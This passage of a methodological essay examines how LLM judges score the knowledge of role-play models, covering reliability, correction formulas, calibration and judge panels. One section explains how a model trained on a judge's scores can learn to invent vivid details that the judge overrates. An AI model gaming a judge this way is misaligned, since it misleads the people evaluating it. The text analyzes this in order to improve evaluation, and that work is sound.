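Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies. If two annotators make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability. Here it is 0.88, so the maximum correlation a judge could be expected to reach with the ratings is √0.88, or about 0.94. GPT-5.1 reached roughly 87% to 90% of that maximum.

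If the ratings had a reliability of only 0.50, the maximum correlation would be 0.71, which is what CharacterJudge gets for boundary consistency in Chinese. A mediocre judge could get that score against reliable ratings, but so could an excellent judge if the ratings were unreliable. To tell which is the case, we would need to know how often the annotators agreed before they settled their differences.

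This calculation fails if the annotators make the same errors. If both enjoy vivid details and neither checks dates, they will agree that the reply about Beethoven's mother sewing in Vienna is excellent, and a judge model that also favors vivid details will seem almost perfect. In addition, GPT-5.1's high correlations are for qualities such as logic and attractiveness, so they don't show that it would detect a wrong teacher or an impossible date.

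### Agreement between judges

Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro score the replies and found over 99% agreement with GPT-5.1. They calculated this figure by comparing the judges' average scores for each system and subtracting the typical percentage difference from 100%, so it doesn't show how often the judges gave the same reply the same score. For their best system, GPT-5.1's four averages were 4.22, 3.78, 4.37 and 4.27, while Gemini's were 4.25, 3.81, 4.39 and 4.31.

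Averages can hide large disagreements. If one judge gives two replies 5 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 5, both average 4. The percentages are also high partly because all the averages are close to 4. A judge that gave every reply exactly 4 would still have more than 93% agreement with GPT-5.1 on this system. The two judges give similar scores on average, but this comparison doesn't show whether they penalize the same flaws.

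Two judges that agree on every reply may be making the same mistakes, and shared mistakes make them look more reliable by raising their agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain a plausible fabrication, and each judge catches five of these and never flags a good reply. If both catch the same five, they agree on all 100 replies but miss 15 fabrications. If their misses are independent, they agree on 92.5 replies on average.

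Different judge models may make the same errors. They learn from overlapping texts, so they may have picked up the same false story about Beethoven, and they usually receive the same profile with the same omissions. Two judges that each miss more than half the errors must also miss some of the same ones. The average model on RoleKE-Bench failed about 70% of the questions with plausible errors. If two judges each missed 70% of the errors in a set of replies, at least 40% would escape both.

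A second judge from a different company is still a good way to detect favoritism, such as GPT-4 ranking itself first in CharacterEval. A reference, such as the true memory in RoleKE-Bench, is likely to help more than adding another judge in catching errors that both judges would miss.

### Training towards a judge's score

A judge's errors matter more when developers use the scores it gives to train a model. Typically, the role-playing model writes several replies, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some replies score well because the judge overrates them, and training reinforces those along with the good ones.

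A judge might add 1 point for each vivid detail and subtract 3 for each fabrication it detects. If it detects 30% of fabrications, an invented detail earns an average of 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 points, so training slightly encourages invention. If it detects 80%, an invented detail loses an average of 1.4 points. A judge may therefore work reasonably well on ordinary replies but fail as a training target, because the trained model produces more of the replies that the judge scores incorrectly.

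For this reason, training a model to raise its CharacterRM scores for exposure and accuracy would be risky. The model could learn to say more about the character's life without becoming more accurate.

Other researchers have used CharacterRM to measure whether their own training worked, as in the 2025 paper on persona-aware contrastive learning. Using a judge only for measurement is safer than training on its scores, but researchers who try many versions of a method and keep the one with the highest score are still selecting for the judge's errors, though less strongly. A reported gain under CharacterRM is therefore more convincing if human raters see it too.

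Zhou and colleagues did have people evaluate a model trained with CharacterJudge. They fine-tuned CharacterGLM-6B, a small role-playing model, on highly rated replies, then trained it to prefer replies that CharacterJudge scored highly. Ten people chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. The final model won 42.2% of turns against the original and lost 34.3%, with the rest tied. Fine-tuning alone gave no advantage (38.4% against 38.7%), so the gain seems to come from the judge's scores.

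The lead is modest, about 32 turns if the comparison covered the 400 turns the paper describes. People also chose the better reply overall, which is weak evidence of the model's knowledge. The final model might have become more accurate or just more entertaining, and a person chatting with it wouldn't necessarily notice a false date.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 provided the training reward and also scored the results. They trained only the model that takes notes on the conversation, while a separate, fixed model wrote the replies. This left less opportunity for the system to learn any phrases that GPT-5.1 overrates. The version trained on the reward averaged only 4.16, compared with 4.15 for a version trained on examples, so there was little sign of inflated scores.

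Gemini 3 Pro, which was not used for the training reward, gave the final system similar averages. This makes it less likely that the training exploited a quirk of GPT-5.1 alone, but both judges could still overrate the same things. Human ratings of replies from before and after the training would be a better test, because they could show whether the character improved along with the judge's scores.

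## How should knowledge scores be checked and reported?

A tester can avoid much of a judge's unreliability by labeling the questions and setting the scoring rules before the judge reads any replies. Two people should first decide independently whether the character could answer each question, noting the passage and the moment in the story that settle it. They should finish before any model answers, because a persuasive reply can make a doubtful label look right. Questions that the record doesn't settle, such as whether Beethoven met Mozart, need a separate label. The tester also has to state whether an invented detail counts as an error when the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

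The judge should then receive the passage that settles the item and, for an out-of-scope question, a note of what the character couldn't know. Reference material helps human raters too. In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 test of legal question answering, two of the researchers rated answers with the official answer and the relevant laws in front of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, was 0.88, although the task required no legal expertise.

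A profile is a poor substitute for the passage when checking knowledge. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) requires its judge to rate consistency using only the supplied profile, ignoring any other information about the character. This is sensible for personality and style, but in a knowledge test it would give no credit for true facts outside the profile.

If the answer is a single name or place, a program can usually replace the judge. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a model names the right murderer, and uses a judge with reference answers only for open explanations of the crime. Claude had a higher role-playing mark than GPT-4V (7.89 against 6.43 out of 10) but named the murderer less often (19% against 24%). The program still needs a list of alternative names, and a person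 needs to spot-check its results, because an answer such as "It certainly wasn't Rovantini" can contain the right name and still be wrong.

### Labelling a sample by hand

For replies that do need a judge, people should label a random sample from every model tested. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts gives two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of replies with a real error that the judge flags.
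- **Specificity** is the share of replies without an error that the judge leaves unflagged.

An overall agreement rate can hide a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge agreed with people on 88% of answers, but it rejected an answer that people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases and did the reverse in only 0.9%. As a result, it put the model's accuracy at 62%, while people put it at 72%. A high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee close agreement either. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) found that 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better.

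A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right, while its specificity is the share of responses without hallucinations that it leaves unflagged. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, reports that its judge caught 93% of hallucinations with a precision of 0.89 on 138 hand-labelled responses. Those figures fit 42 of 45 hallucinations caught and 5 false alarms among the other 93 responses, which would make the specificity about 95%. If hallucinations were rarer, precision would fall even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

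The people labelling should not see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed them, which may have biased the labels towards the judge's verdicts. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the labelling was blind at first, but the researchers then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. This corrects some mistakes but misses any that the labeller and the judge share. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors in the human labels carry through to the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity.

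### Correcting the observed error rate

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, dealt with the same problem in medicine. The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, because a test misses some cases and raises some false alarms. For a judge, the observed error rate is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

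The first part counts the errors that the judge catches, and the rest counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with other corrections. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of *correct* answers, so their sensitivity is what this section calls specificity, and vice versa. Anyone who uses published figures should check which definitions they follow.

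Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies from each of two models, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 25% | 20% |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Calculation | 0.15 ÷ 0.55 | 0.10 ÷ 0.30 |
| Corrected error rate | 27% | 33% |

Model B has a lower observed error rate than Model A, but a higher one after correction. Model A has about 273 replies with errors. The judge catches 177 of them and wrongly flags 73 good replies, so it flags 250 in total. Model B has about 333 replies with errors, but its errors are subtler, like the swap of Amenda for Rovantini, so the judge catches only 133. It also wrongly flags 67 good replies, for a total of 200.

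The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is zero, the judge flags good and bad replies at the same rate, so no formula can recover the true rate.

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. If a character leaks a secret in 1% of replies, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 will report a leak rate of 1.9%, nearly double the true rate. A tester who wants to rank several models that hardly ever leak needs a judge with extremely high specificity, or a program in place of the judge.

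### Why one calibration can't serve every model

Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from hand labels is called calibration. Calibrating the judge once and using the result for every model can make comparisons between models less accurate. In the example, applying model A's sensitivity to model B would give B a corrected rate of 18% instead of 33%, and B's apparent lead would grow from 5 points to 9.

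Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

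A judge model can miss more of one model's errors than another's because it makes some of the same errors itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to mark those of many others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it marks.

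A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* was wrong about 2% of the time on films from MovieLens but 22% of the time on Amazon's catalog. A role-play judge could easily be reliable for Harry Potter but unreliable for a minor character, so the hand-labelled sample should include both famous and minor characters.

Some benchmarks still check their judge on answers from only one model. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, had people label 300 answers from GPT-5.2 and found that its judge was correct on about 93% of them. This is good evidence that the judge is accurate on GPT-5.2's answers, but not on those of the other models it scored. *ANIMASK* goes further by splitting some of its human checks by the model that played the character.

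A calibration can sometimes be reused. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of wrong answers changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They might stay the same for a new batch of similar questions to the same model, but this is much less likely for a new model with a different style and different mistakes.

### How many labels are enough?

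The corrected rate is uncertain because both the scored replies and the hand-labelled ones are samples. Its standard error is approximately:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ J

Here p is the observed error rate in n replies, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled replies without and with errors. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. A weak judge makes the estimate less precise because the formula divides by J, so halving J doubles the standard error even if nothing else changes.

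This table gives 95% intervals for the two invented models, using the simple formula and random samples for hand labelling. "Hand labels alone" means reporting the error rate people found in the sample and ignoring the judge.

| Hand labels per model | A, corrected | B, corrected | A, hand labels alone | B, hand labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% to 46% | 0% to 69% | 15% to 40% | 20% to 46% |
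| 200 | 17% to 37% | 14% to 52% | 21% to 33% | 27% to 40% |
| 800 | 21% to 34% | 21% to 45% | 24% to 30% | 30% to 37% |

With 200 labels per model, the corrected rates can't show which model is better, because B's true rate could be anywhere from 16 points below A's to 28 points above it. The hand labels alone give narrower intervals than the corrected rates at every sample size in the table, so the tester would have done better to ignore the judge's verdicts.

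Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a model judge's scores for its errors beats using hand labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited replies. To meet their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct on more than 85% of each, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

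Improving the judge can help more than adding labels. If the passage raised the judge's sensitivity to 0.95 and its specificity to 0.98 for both models, the intervals with 200 labels each would shrink to 23% to 31% for A and 29% to 37% for B. The interval for the difference would just exclude zero, which 200 hand-labelled replies alone wouldn't achieve.

Fiedler generally prefers another correction, called PPI++. It starts with the error rate in the hand-labelled replies, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all replies and its rate on the labelled ones. With a weak judge, that fraction approaches zero, so the result stays close to the hand-labelled error rate. In the invented example, PPI++ would narrow the hand-label intervals by at most 18% for A and 6% for B. It is safer than dividing by a tiny J, but it can still be wrong. In the biology comparison,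 it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not contain the true value.

In-scope and out-of-scope questions need separate rates, for the same reasons that apply to refusals, each with its own confidence interval. If a character properly refuses 21 of 30 out-of-scope questions, the refusal rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 83%. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either way would take roughly 320 out-of-scope questions.

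Replies about the same character are not fully independent, so confidence intervals that treat them as independent are usually too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on reviews of scientific papers, and it handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers. A role-play tester could resample whole characters. When two models answer the same questions, each resample should keep their replies paired.

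### What a panel of judges fixes

Averaging several judges' scores reduces random errors and the influence of any one judge's taste. In *PingPong*, Gusev (2024) had models play eight characters in eight situations, with another model acting as the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored the conversations. Five people rated samples of 250 English and 265 Russian conversations, and the table shows each judge's Spearman correlation with the average human ratings.

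| Quality | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency, English | 0.448 | 0.396 | 0.460 |
| Character consistency, Russian | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.435 |
| Entertainment, English | 0.616 | 0.541 | 0.646 |
| Entertainment, Russian | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.617 |
| Overall, English | 0.554 | 0.517 | 0.604 |
| Overall, Russian | 0.547 | 0.550 | 0.612 |

The average did better than either judge on the overall score. It also did well in both languages, although Claude judged character consistency better in English and GPT-4o judged it better in Russian. But on character consistency, the closest of these qualities to knowledge, the average beat the better judge by only about 0.01, far too little to be reliable with samples of this size. On language fluency, the average did slightly worse than the better judge in each language.

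*PingPong* also shows why readers need more than the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in English with 4.65, but its interval of ±0.07 includes the 4.63 scored by two Llama models. It was also one of the two judges. Gusev reports refusals separately, and 28% of Claude's English conversations contained one.

Panels do much less about errors that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, which is close to checking a character's claim against a script. Each item had labels from 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is:

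effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

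Newer judges have this problem too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models and other frontier models raised this number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%).

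Hossain and colleagues also warn against counting each vote as a separate piece of evidence, because ten judges reading 100 replies don't provide 1,000 independent observations. On one set of items, 28% of comparisons looked statistically significant when the researchers pooled the votes but not when they treated each item as one observation.

Choosing the best single judge requires hand labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, but it chose that judge using the same items it used for the comparison, which favors the single judge. Testers can compare a jury with a single judge on a labelled sample, but if they have no labels, a jury may be safer than an arbitrary judge.

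In the correction formula, a panel counts as one judge with its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.90, and the tester counts a reply as wrong if either flags it. If their mistakes are independent, sensitivity rises to 0.64 and specificity falls to 0.81, so J improves from 0.30 to 0.45. If they catch the same errors and raise the same false alarms, all three figures stay the same as for a single judge.

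### What to look for in a published score

- The number of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, who labelled them, and whether invented details count as errors.
- What the judge saw: the settling passage, a profile, or only the reply.
- The exact judge model and prompt. Song and colleagues also fixed which companies could run their judge, so that requests couldn't silently go to a different version.
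- The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model tested, with the number of hand labels behind them.
- Both the observed and the corrected error rates.
- Separate rates for correct answers, over-refusals and proper refusals.
- Intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's calibration, especially where two models are close.
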